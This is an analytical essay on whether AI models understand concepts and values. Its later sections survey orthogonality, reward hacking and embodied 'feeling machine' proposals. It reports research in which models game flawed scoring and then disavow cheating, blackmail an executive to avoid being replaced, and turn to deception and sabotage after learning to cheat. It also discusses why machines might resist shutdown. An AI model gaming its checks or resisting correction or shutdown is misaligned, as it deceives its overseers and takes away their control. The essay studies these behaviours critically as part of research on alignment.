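Large models do something similar among many other things. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe how Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They also discuss an experiment in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and asked what else to check. The model suggested disturbed vision, as a doctor might. The researchers traced the computation and found that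 the symptoms had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that these had activated features for its other symptoms. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model asked about appetite instead, which fits a rival diagnosis. So the model hadn't simply matched the words in the question to words that often follow them.

But most of what researchers find is less orderly. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one pathway to estimate that the answer is near 92 and another to work out that it ends in 5, then combines the two to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Twenty searches for the circuit behind a task in GPT-2, a small model, found several circuits that had little in common but could each do the task. Queloz and Beckmann compare a model to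 a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors. The jury still delivers a single verdict, even though some of the notes are expert and some are guesswork.

This would help explain the poem that didn't rhyme. We usually expect a person who can explain something to be able to use it, because in people these abilities tend to go together. In a model, separate mechanisms may produce the definition and the poem, so one can be good while the other is bad. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that we should credit a model with understanding only to the extent that it has a sound internal mechanism for a task, and that this mechanism reliably activates and determines the answer. A model may therefore have a sound mechanism and still answer badly because other mechanisms override it.

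One difficulty is that a pocket calculator seems to qualify. Its circuits follow the rules of addition, work for every sum that fits on the display, and fully determine the result. Queloz and Beckmann could accept that it has a very small amount of understanding, since they treat soundness as a matter of degree. Or they could appeal to the other levels and say that the calculator has no concept of a number, because nothing in it connects 7 with seven sheep or the seventh month. The second answer is more plausible, but it makes understanding "seven" depend on a wide network of other concepts, which is harder to find in a model than a single circuit.

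The evidence is also incomplete, because the tracing methods work on a simplified copy of the model and leave part of the computation unexplained. Each trace covers a single answer, so it can justify some trust in that diagnosis but not in the model's medical answers in general.

### When behaviour and mechanism are both known

Researchers could know exactly how a model produces everything it says about burns and still disagree about whether it understands "pain". It isn't obvious that their disagreement would be about a fact. Similarly, the jurors of 1818 and the naturalist could have agreed on everything about a whale's lungs and still disagreed about whether it was a fish.

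Queloz and Beckmann deny that the question is merely verbal. A doctor who gets an unexpected diagnosis from a model has to decide whether to trust it, and she can't tell from the model's average score whether it is right about this unusual patient. She needs to know whether the diagnosis depended on how the disease works or on superficial clues. They argue that anyone who tries to describe this difference without the word "understanding", for instance as pattern-matching that tracks the structure of the disease, ends up reinventing the concept under another name.

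They are right that the distinction is factual and that the doctor needs it. It's less clear that only the word "understanding" can express it. An engineer also wants to know whether a bridge has stood for fifty years because its design is sound or because no heavy lorry has ever crossed it, and can find out without attributing understanding to the bridge. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends saying which tasks a system can reliably perform, and treating it as a separate question whether the system has anything like human understanding or agency.

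In 2011, Chalmers proposed a useful test for verbal disputes, which is to ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides still disagree about anything. Without the word "understand", they could still ask whether the chatbot would give good advice about an injury nobody had ever described, and whether its state for "pain" connects injury with distress and the wish for relief. A full account of the chatbot's behaviour and workings would answer both of these factual questions. For "prime number", it's hard to think of much else they could disagree about, except whether caring about the right answer adds anything.

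With "pain" there is at least one more question, whether the chatbot feels anything. Most philosophers regard that as a question of fact, but they don't agree on a theory that would determine the answer from a complete description of the model. Even if they agreed on one and it showed that the chatbot feels nothing, one side would say that the chatbot therefore doesn't fully understand "pain", and the other that it understands pain without feeling it. They would then agree about everything the chatbot does and lacks, and disagree only about how much the word "understand" should cover.

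## Knowing human values without caring about them

Anyone who relies on an AI system needs to know what it will do with what it knows, however broadly people use the word "understand". Patrick agrees that he ought to help a stranger facing persecution but can't be bothered to. A much more capable machine with the same attitude to everything people value would be dangerous. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what people value. How hard that is depends partly on whether a system can know what people intend or value without acting on it.

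### Any goal at any level of intelligence

Discussions usually start from the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom (2012) presented in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate more and more digits of pi. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very stupid system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent one that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

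Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrates this with a man invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain normally except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be superb at planning, and that planning ability is what matters for predicting what a powerful system could do.

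Bostrom's orthogonality thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, but doesn't depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs did motivate by themselves, a machine might have stronger desires, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might also be so alien that it had nothing much like beliefs or desires.

All this concerns what is possible. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version of the thesis, that people who could build a human-level AI could give it any of an extremely broad range of goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for defending the bare possibility and then talking as if hostile AI were likely. This criticism is fair, because we can't infer from the possibility of a sand-counting genius how often training would produce one, especially if the training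 data is full of human values. The thesis only removes one reason for confidence, the hope that enough intelligence will make any machine good.

### The genie that knows

In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which repeatedly resets time until the future fits a description. A man uses it to get his mother out of a burning building, and specifies that she should end up far from it. The building explodes and throws her body clear. He could add a button to press whenever he regrets a result, and make futures in which he presses it extremely unlikely. But a burning beam could then crush him before he reaches the button. That future also fits the description. A human rescuer wouldn't need to be told that the mother should be alive.

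The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so it's natural to object that an intelligent machine would know what the man meant. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore similarly argued that a machine that couldn't tell human pleasure from a world of people on dopamine drips would be too confused about everything else ever to become powerful. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, also denied that ethical behaviour would be especially hard to build in. He suggested choosing some admirable people from history and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. It could work out what they would have disapproved of by reading about their lives.

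Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, answered this kind of objection in 2013 with the slogan that the genie knows, but doesn't care. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A machine intelligent enough to be dangerous could work out what we meant.
2. It would use this knowledge to serve whatever goals it already had.
3. It would get those goals from its programmers, before it was clever enough to understand what they really wanted.
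4. So its later understanding wouldn't correct a mistake in its goals.

The third step is meant to rule out simply telling the machine to do what we mean. The programmers would have to give an early, fairly stupid version of the machine a criterion for "what we mean". If they got the criterion slightly wrong, the mature machine would go on pursuing the wrong thing even though it knew the programmers regretted their mistake.

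That step fits a machine whose programmers write its goals in code and which then improves itself, but it fits language models less well. A language model learns a great deal about what people mean before developers train it to follow instructions, so it can draw on that knowledge when told to "do what I mean". This weakens the argument considerably, but the second step doesn't depend on when the model learns what people mean. Developers still have to train the model to act on what it knows about their wishes, and they can't assume they have succeeded just because it describes those wishes well.

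### If understanding brought motivation

A motivational internalist can deny that the genie knows human values. If fully understanding "wrong" involves being motivated by it, then a machine that really understood morality would be motivated to act morally. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate anyone who fully understands them, a large part of Bostrom's graph must be empty.

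Bostrom considered this possibility and replied that a machine could plan perfectly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to comprehend moral facts fully. On this view, the graph has an empty region only if high intelligence brings full moral comprehension, which internalism alone doesn't establish.

If internalists are right that understanding a moral concept requires being motivated by it, a machine without that motivation has only the "inverted-commas" concept of wrongness, meaning that it knows which acts people *call* wrong. It could still use that knowledge to predict who would object to a plan, argue persuasively that the plan was fair, and carry it out. Similarly, a fraudster is more dangerous if he knows what his victims regard as honest. The machine could therefore be dangerous even if it doesn't truly understand morality.

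Even if a machine understood morality, internalism would offer limited reassurance. Most internalists claim only that moral understanding brings some motivation, so a machine with a faint reluctance to harm people and a powerful drive to count sand would fit their view. Reassurance would require the much stronger claim that the motivation from moral understanding outweighs other drives.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues for the hopeful conclusion in another way, starting from how a machine could acquire a complicated goal. The goal "maximise paperclips" doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether clips count if they are 20 nanometres long or will never hold any paper because the machine has turned all the paper and people into clips. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal was.

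This seems impossible at first. Learning requires a standard of success, and whatever standard the machine used to correct its final goal would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen's solution is that the standard can be coherence. People who want to be happy often have only a vague idea of what that involves, and they work it out by making their aims fit together and fit what they know about the world. He then argues as follows:

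1. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future self. A woman who books a painful operation for Tuesday, knowing that on Tuesday she will do anything to escape it, is at war with herself.
2. Software can copy and alter itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a descendant that carries on its goals.
3. There is no sharp line looking backwards either. The machine's designers are its predecessors, and what they wanted helps to settle what its own goal is.
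4. The designers' aims overlap with other people's and conflict with them, so the machine has to find a goal that makes the best sense of everyone's. Petersen thinks that this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

The third step looks weakest. A daughter may know that her parents had her so that someone would take over the farm, and see no reason to become a farmer. People can know that natural selection shaped their desires because those desires helped their ancestors reproduce, and still use contraception. A machine that knows where its goal came from can learn what its makers intended, but it can coherently use that information without adopting their intentions.

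Petersen accepts that a tyrant who wanted to maximise suffering might be thoroughly coherent, so he also needs the claims about predecessors. He says the argument fails for a machine whose goal is simple enough to program directly, such as making as many copies as possible of one exactly specified piece of wire. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical. A long chain of plausible claims can easily have a probability that low, since six independent claims that are each 82% likely have only about a 30% chance of all being true.

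### Whether the argument uses two notions of intelligence

The usual argument that AI threatens humanity combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that both premises are true but that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The claim about losing control concerns *general* intelligence, which covers everything the human mind can do and more, while the orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

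Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect such a program to realise that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. They don't expect it to realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They ask why a program that can look beyond the game and think of bribery couldn't also consider whether winning is worth it. Humans do this all the time. A father playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

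Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could certainly ask which goal to pursue. But it would need a standard for answering, and if winning at Go were its only final goal, that standard would be which goal led to more wins. Keeping its present goal would nearly always lead to the most. Similarly, it could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and not be deterred, because it isn't trying to keep them.

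He does describe one way to change such a machine's goal. A more powerful AI captures a machine whose only goal is paperclips and threatens to smash the machine and every paperclip the AI can find, unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the machine agrees, the AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine rewrites its goal for the sake of the paperclips.

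So Häggström thinks both premises need only instrumental intelligence, because a machine that could outplan humanity would be out of our control whether or not it questioned its goals. Müller and Cannon come close to granting the practical point, since they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage. But they are right that anyone who defines superintelligence to include ethical reasoning must explain why that reasoning wouldn't change what the machine does. They consider the suggestion that the machine might have moral insight without moral motivation, and reply that this is an extra assumption that needs its own defence.

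Häggström's explanation assumes that the machine has a stable final goal. He admits that this is partly circular, because a machine that was bound to discover morality and follow it couldn't have a stable goal of making paperclips. But a machine would be bound to do so only if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Even if they were true, people might not be safe, since the true morality could require turning all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure.

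Häggström concludes that the hope reduces the risk but does not remove it. If *r* is the risk when these conditions fail and *p* is the chance that they hold and protect us, the overall risk is (1 − *p*)*r*. With Petersen's figure of 30% for *p*, a risk of 10% would fall to 7%.

Language models complicate this exchange because nobody writes a single final goal into them. They acquire many tendencies from the text they learn from and from later training, and these can conflict, much as people's aims do. Häggström suggests that the human habit of questioning our goals may come more from confusion about what we want than from intelligence. A model with equally mixed tendencies might question its aims too. A better tendency might then correct a worse one, but the opposite could also happen.

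### What language models changed

By 2023 GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions about as sensibly as most people, and some observers concluded that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had been wrong about how hard alignment would be. The researcher Matthew Barnett made a more careful claim that year in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He recalled MIRI treating the *specification* of human values as a serious problem, though he didn't accuse it of thinking that AI would fail to understand them. Solving the specification problem would mean producing something people could consult to reliably tell good outcomes from bad ones. He thought GPT-4 did this nearly as well as an ordinary person, and that one of the predicted difficulties had therefore turned out to be much smaller than expected.

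Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their colleague Nate Soares disagreed. They said they had always expected a sufficiently capable AI to predict human judgements, including moral ones, and had said so for more than fifteen years. They thought the hard part was getting the right content into the system's own preferences. On this view, the Outcome Pump would be no safer if it could also give a good explanation of why people love their mothers. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* anticipates this reply and accepts the distinction between understanding values and caring about them, but maintains that specifying values was supposed to be an additional obstacle.

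Barnett is right that GPT-4's ability to understand human values makes alignment easier. Developers can train one model using another model's judgements, and no longer need to write a formula for human welfare. Whether alignment is easier matters more than who predicted what, which depends partly on how one reads old essays.

How much a model's knowledge of human values helps depends on how its judgments are used. Suppose a model judges 999 out of 1,000 plans correctly but gives its highest score to the remaining one, which is a disaster. It will almost always be right about a plan picked at random, but a system that searches for the highest-scoring plan will choose the disaster every time. A model that judges as well as an ordinary person could therefore be adequate for giving advice and still be a bad target for a powerful system to optimize.

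MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a harmless case of something similar at OpenAI. During training, the scoring model gave higher marks to outputs that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures. The models in training learned to mention them, developers used the results to train further models, and several ended up fixated on creatures. None of them had to misunderstand what users wanted for this to happen, because training reinforced whatever scored well.

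Barnett also claimed, more boldly, that models like GPT-4 follow instructions as people intend them and don't merely predict what people want. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he accepts that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its training generalised well, as a person's moral education can. He adds that this wouldn't show that systems smarter than humans will be easy to align. His reading suited ordinary conversations with GPT-4 in 2023, when the model usually had nothing to gain by ignoring what people meant.

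### Models that state a rule and break it

When a program scores a model's work automatically, the model can get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the task was meant to require. This is called *reward hacking*. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports clear examples from several developers' models on software development and AI research tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, doesn't think the models misunderstood their users. When asked, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew their behaviour wasn't what the user intended. Unclear instructions are also an unlikely explanation, because METR had tested the tasks on both people and AI agents to make sure the instructions were clear.

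Reminding a model of what the designer wants may not help either. MIRI reports a reward hacking rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% with an added request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. The increase could be chance if there were only a few dozen runs, but a model that cheated only because it didn't know what the designer wanted should have cheated less once the prompt raised the question. Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning for reasoning, which makes models better at difficult problems, also makes them exploit flawed scoring substantially more often.

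In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of more serious misconduct, which tested sixteen models from several developers in fictional workplace scenarios. One scenario was an earlier version of the story about the office assistant who can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then did it anyway. Explicit instructions against such misconduct made it less common but didn't stop it.

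These scenarios left the models few other ways to achieve their goals, so the results don't show how often a model would behave like this in a real office. The models may also have treated the scenarios as fiction. Anthropic examined what Claude Opus 4 wrote about its situation and found that it blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in about 7% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. One would expect the opposite if it committed blackmail only because it thought nothing was at stake. However, it is hard to know how far a model's written reasoning reflects what determines its behaviour.

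In Anthropic's 2026 work on emotion vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues made Claude commit blackmail more often by strengthening its "desperate" vector. This presumably taught Claude nothing new about whether blackmail is wrong, so its conduct seems to have changed while its moral knowledge stayed the same. The researchers could check this by asking the altered model for its opinion of blackmail. If it still condemned blackmail as firmly as before, that would be good evidence that a model's knowledge of a norm and its tendency to follow it can vary separately.

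### Shallow understanding or missing motivation

Such failures could also mean that the models' grasp of the norm is shallow. A model might be able to state the rule against cheating without being able to apply it as it works, much as GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme and then write a poem that didn't rhyme. When METR asks a model about its behaviour afterwards, the model reads a record of what it did and judges it as a bystander might. Its answer shows that it can recognise cheating, but not that it recognised this as cheating at the time. Similarly, a student who can define plagiarism may copy a paragraph without noticing that she is plagiarising, or may notice and copy it anyway.

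Another Anthropic study from 2025 gives some reason to think that the norm was more than a phrase to repeat. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated ways, including deception and sabotage. When the researchers told a model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this case, it still learned to exploit them but showed much less of the other misconduct. The cheating was the same, but the instruction changed whether it counted as breaking a rule. If the model had learned the difference between permitted and forbidden only as words, it's hard to see why that difference would have affected what else it learned.

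To separate the two explanations properly, researchers could give a model many tasks that contain shortcuts, some of which the user would welcome and some of which the user would object to. They would vary whether each shortcut raised the score, and the model would learn this before it chose. The explanations then predict different results:

| Test | If the grasp is shallow | If the motivation is missing |
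|---|---|---|
| Forbidden shortcuts that gain nothing | The model takes many of them | It takes few |
| Permitted shortcuts that raise the score | It avoids some by mistake | It takes nearly all |
| Internal state for "the user would object" | Weak or absent as it acts | Active as it acts |
| Extra practice at recognising cheating | It cheats less | It cheats about as often |

The third test would be the most informative and the hardest. Researchers would first have to find an internal state that tracks users' objections across many kinds of task, then check whether it was active just before the model took a forbidden shortcut. If it was, they could strengthen it. If the model then stopped cheating, it would have had the knowledge all along, but that knowledge would have had too little influence on its choice of action.

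Internalists and externalists would disagree about whether such a model had fully grasped "wrong", but both would recommend strengthening the connection between what the model knows and what it does. Teaching the model more about what users want would help only if it lacked that knowledge. The prompts in MIRI's report are a crude substitute for the fourth test, but they suggest that models often have it already.

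## Building AI with bodies, needs or human-like concepts

People usually avoid touching a stove they know is hot, because a burn would hurt. Some researchers hope to connect an AI system's knowledge to its actions in a similar way, by building machines that can be harmed. Others want AI to have human-like concepts before anyone tries to teach it human values, or want it to learn which human choices are mistakes.

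### Machines that can be damaged

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) criticize AI researchers for defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals the machine is achieving. They think a machine should have at least one goal of its own, which is to keep itself going, as living things do through homeostasis.

Man and Damasio's plan relies on soft robotics. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes a robot that could use sensors throughout its soft skin to detect a cut that threatened the parts underneath, then start repairing it. A metal robot whose owners keep it charged and cool has nothing comparable to monitor. Man and Damasio expect a robot that linked such internal signals with what it saw and heard to have an equivalent of feelings. They also expect it to cope better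 in unfamiliar surroundings, because its programmers wouldn't have to list every danger in advance.

They suggest two rules for such a robot, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". The second requires more than recognising emotions. Crable explains in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that human sociopaths can learn to read other people's feelings and respond suitably without sharing them, and that chatbots that produce sympathetic replies may be doing much the same. Leonardo Christov-Moore, Damasio and colleagues argued in 2023 that a machine must itself be vulnerable to have the kind of empathy that would stop it from hurting people.

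Crable also reports early results from the psychologist Roshni Lulla, who finds it easy to prompt chatbots into callous personas, while strongly prosocial prompts leave them roughly neutral. That may only be because developers have already trained these chatbots to be polite, leaving little room for a prompt to make them more caring.

In one version of Damasio's idea, for which he has a US patent, designers choose internal variables to represent the machine's health and arrange for undesirable actions to upset their balance. But the designers then have to specify which actions are undesirable, and the man with the Outcome Pump had the same difficulty. A burn harms a hand without anyone having to define it as harmful. If a machine's "health" declines only when it breaks a rule that its designers wrote, the decline is just a penalty for breaking that rule.

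Kadambi and colleagues want to add internal variables to multimodal models. These variables don't require a body with soft skin, and according to UCLA Health they could include signals for processing load and confidence. A model that became less certain might check a drug dose before recommending it. USC Chan reports that the researchers expect such mechanisms to act as guardrails that favour empathic responses over antisocial ones. The uncertainty signal sounds useful, but a model could have one without having anything at stake, so its success wouldn't show that AI must have needs.

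Kadambi and colleagues also propose tests of internal states. In one, two agents' internal states affect each other, and researchers see whether either agent shares resources when the other is in distress. Another concerns self-monitoring, which is harder to test than it looks because a model that criticises its own previous answer may only be reading it as it would read anyone else's text. In their simulations of rest and food, a model would score highly for putting its own stability before its instructions, though people worried about controlling AI might prefer a low score.

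### Agents that share food

Most of these proposals are untested, but a simulation in Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man's *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gives some evidence about what makes an agent with needs help another. They based it on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. In the simplest version, two agents each have an energy level that is either high or low. A high level has a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and a low level stays low until the agent gets food. Only one agent, the *possessor*, can reach the food. At each step it either eats the food or passes it to its partner, and whichever agent gets the food has its energy set to high. The partner can't do anything. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

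The possessor learns by reinforcement. A number called the *drive* measures how undesirable its energy level is, and its reward is proportional to how much the drive falls. The drive is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when energy is high, and −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, when energy is low. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor:

- It has only its own drive and can't see the partner's energy.
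- It can see the partner's energy, which they call *cognitive empathy*.
- It can't see the partner's energy, but its drive includes the partner's, so that *D* = *D*(possessor) + 0.5 × *D*(partner). They call this *affective empathy*.
- It has both kinds of empathy.

A one-step example shows the effect of the coupling. Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. If the possessor eats, nothing changes. If it passes the food, the partner's drive falls by 2.94, while the possessor's own drive rises by only 0.29 on average, because it has a 10% chance of becoming hungry.

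| | Eat | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect on own drive | 0 | −0.29 |
| Effect of partner's drive at half weight | 0 | +1.47 |
| Total without coupling | 0 | −0.29 |
| Total with coupling | 0 | +1.18 |

The trained agents behaved as this calculation suggests. Without coupling, the possessor rarely passed food, even when it could see that its partner was starving, but with coupling it kept both agents alive for long periods. A coupled possessor that could see its partner's energy passed food mainly when the partner needed it, while one that couldn't passed food very often as a precaution.

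Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two environments where agents had to move to fetch food. In one, both agents roamed a field, and an agent whose energy fell too low couldn't move until the other fed it. Coupled agents learned to bring food to an immobile partner.

In another experiment, the possessor had to work out its partner's energy from an "expression", a set of five numbers calculated from the energy level by a fixed formula. The possessor first learned to read its own expressions, then applied what it had learned to its partner's. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in a corridor where the possessor had to carry food from one end to the other.

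| Possessor | Trained to read its own expressions | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the partner's expression, no coupling | 356 | 368 |
| Coupled, but doesn't otherwise see it | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupled and sees it | 2,625 | 1,125 |

Agents in the corridor lose 0.003 units of energy per step and die when they are 1 unit below their ideal level. A partner that started at the ideal level and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the uncoupled possessors seem to have let their partners starve.

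One agent could read the other's expressions because both used the same formula to produce them. A robot couldn't learn to read human faces this way, because its internal states, such as a low battery, don't produce human expressions. It would need to learn from examples of people, as language models already do.

The study shows that an agent can know about a need without acting on it, much as Bensinger's genie knows what people want but doesn't care. It gives less support to the hope that vulnerable machines will become kind. Every agent in the study was vulnerable, but only those whose drive Yoshida and Man had written to include the partner helped. In the one-step calculation, any weight above 0.1 on the partner's need makes passing food worthwhile. The weight also determines whom the agent feeds first when both are low on energy. At 0.5, an agent holding food gains 2.94 by eating and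 only 1.47 by feeding an equally hungry partner, so it eats first.

### Whether care could develop without the coupling

Christov-Moore, Juliani, Damasio and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, think that care for others could grow out of an agent's need to stay alive. They take two conditions from Heidegger and restate them in reinforcement learning terms. First, the agent is part of its environment, so events can damage its sensors, its limbs or the program that chooses its actions. Second, the agent must keep working to avoid drifting into states from which it can never act again. Simulated agents usually start afresh when a run ends, but these agents wouldn't.

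An agent like this needs to keep its options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues express this as *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future. In a world where actions have predictable results, empowerment is log₂ *n* bits, where *n* is the number of different states the agent can bring about within some period. A robot that can get to any of 8 rooms has 3 bits of empowerment. If a coworker can unlock another 8 rooms, the robot has 4 bits, which gives it a reason to keep the coworker fit for work. A robot with a dead battery has only one possible future state, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

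In addition to the argument from usefulness, they suggest that an agent that is part of the world has no fixed boundary between itself and everything else. It may come to treat anything whose behavior reliably matches its plans as part of itself, including another agent, and protect that agent as it would its own arm.

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite a simulation in which an agent tries to keep its own behaviour as varied as possible, but gives up some of its freedom so that a pet can move around more. The researchers didn't tell the agent to help, but they had included the pet's states among those whose variety it was trying to increase, which resembles Yoshida and Man's coupling. Christov-Moore's group also cites the food-sharing result as support, and acknowledges that helping appeared only when the agent's drive included its partner's. This fits their idea of an expanded self, but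 it doesn't show that an agent would expand its self without a designer's help.

The food-sharing partner can't do anything for the possessor, so that experiment doesn't test whether agents learn to care for those they depend on. The field environment comes closer, because an accident can leave either agent unable to move, and uncoupled agents still didn't help. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the agents valued a reward 1% less for every step they had to wait. A reward 100 steps away counted for 37% of its value, and one 2,000 steps away for about two billionths. The agents therefore had almost no reason to keep a partner alive so that it could rescue them later. Raising the accident rate would be an easy way to test the theory more fairly.

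Even if dependence produced care, the care might end with the dependence. The robot has less reason to look after its helpful colleague once it learns to pick locks.

### The off switch

A machine that wants to stay alive has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and to compete with them for electricity, spare parts and computing time. In the theory of empowerment, a robot that someone has switched off for good has zero bits of empowerment, like one with a dead battery, so an agent that maximises its empowerment will give permanent shutdown the lowest possible rank.

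In 2019, Man and Damasio considered whether a robot with feelings would threaten people. Science News quotes them as saying it wouldn't, as long as it also had empathy. They expect it to behave ethically if its own feelings are always tied to other people's. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. But they argue that an agent powerful enough to reshape the world but with no stake in it may be even more dangerous, and that a vulnerable agent may accept correction more readily because it shares our priorities. They add that an agent that had learned from experience that some damage is permanent would be wary of drastic actions.

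A robot that is cautious about whatever it can't undo would be especially cautious about its own permanent shutdown, which is as irreversible for it as anything can be. Sharing our vulnerability wouldn't ensure that it cooperates with us, because people share that vulnerability with one another and still fight over land and water.

Linking one agent's feelings to another's could also go wrong. In Yoshida and Man's last experiment, the possessor estimates the partner's hunger from the partner's expression and responds to that estimate. A more capable robot with the same design might find that it could lower the estimate by changing the expression, for instance by sedating people who looked upset.

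Proponents have a better reply: machines without needs may resist shutdown too. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself, since it can't achieve the goal if it no longer exists. Anthropic's office assistant had no bodily needs, yet it sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Leaving out needs therefore doesn't remove the problem, but it may make it easier to manage. A machine that protects itself only to finish a job has no reason to object once the job is done, or if its replacement would do the job better, while a machine that values survival for its own sake would still object.

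Homeostasis has one advantage for safety, which is that an agent with a set point can have enough. Yoshida and Man's corridor agents die if their energy rises too far above the ideal level, so a well-fed one has no use for more food. An agent that maximises something never has enough. If it maximises empowerment, for example, more rooms always mean more empowerment. Christov-Moore and colleagues give up much of this advantage by building their theory around empowerment. Even a set point doesn't protect completely, because an agent that plans for next year may still stockpile food.

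### Machines that could fare badly

If designers built a machine for which things could go well or badly, people would have to consider how they treat it. *Artificial consciousness*, a review of research on ethics and machine consciousness, reports a call for a moratorium on research into machine consciousness until 2050, because a conscious machine might suffer. It also describes a robot design by Minoru Asada that simulates a nervous system for pain and is meant to produce empathy. Other researchers have discussed whether engineers could build a conscious system that didn't suffer, perhaps by giving it states like those Buddhist meditators describe.

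Yoshida and Man's method lets agents starve repeatedly until they learn to avoid it. Hardly anyone would think that they mistreated their possessor, a network with 16 units in each layer, but if a machine really felt hunger, every failed run would matter morally.

This creates a dilemma for the proponents. If the machine feels nothing, then by Damasio's standard it lacks what was supposed to make it care. If it does feel, then switching it off or damaging it for an experiment may wrong it, and it would have a motive to resist. Enactivists could avoid the dilemma by saying that things can go badly for an organism that feels nothing, such as a bacterium. But it is harder to see why a machine vulnerable only in that sense would sympathise with anyone.

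### Agreeing on concepts first

A second group of proposals aims to give machines human-like concepts without requiring them to have needs. In 2015 Kaj Sotala called this problem *concept safety*. He worried that an AI might sort familiar cases as people do, then extend its concepts to new cases in ways that people would reject. One of his examples was American property law, which once held that a landowner's property extended upwards without limit. This caused no trouble until there were aeroplanes, and in 1946 the Supreme Court abandoned the rule. An AI that had learned only the old definition would have treated every flight over private land as trespassing. Sotala proposed building systems that know what people use a concept for, so that they can revise it as people would.

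*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers have concentrated on giving AI human values when they first need to make sure that AI and people use matching concepts. An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), makes the argument formally for *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a system watches what someone does and infers the rewards that would explain it. What people value depends on how they think about a situation, so a system that ignores their concepts can draw systematically wrong conclusions about their values. The paper shows that a system can reduce these errors by inferring concepts and values together.

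Suppose a shopping assistant sees a woman buy gummy sweets that contain gelatine, which manufacturers make from animal skin and bones. If it assumes that she thinks of gelatine as an animal product, it will conclude that she probably doesn't object to eating animals. But perhaps she has never thought of sweets that way. Say that she has an even chance of objecting and, separately, an even chance of thinking of gelatine as an animal product. If she objects and thinks of it that way, she buys the sweets 5% of the time, and otherwise half the time. Later she turns down a beef burger, which 95% of objectors and 20% of other people would do. Bayes's rule then gives these probabilities that she objects to eating animals:

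| Evidence | Assistant assumes she shares its concept | Assistant infers her concept too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Buys the sweets | 9% | 35% |
| Also refuses the burger | 32% | 72% |

The first assistant might then order her a beef stew, even though it is trying to serve her values and its arithmetic is correct. The second has noticed the more likely explanation.

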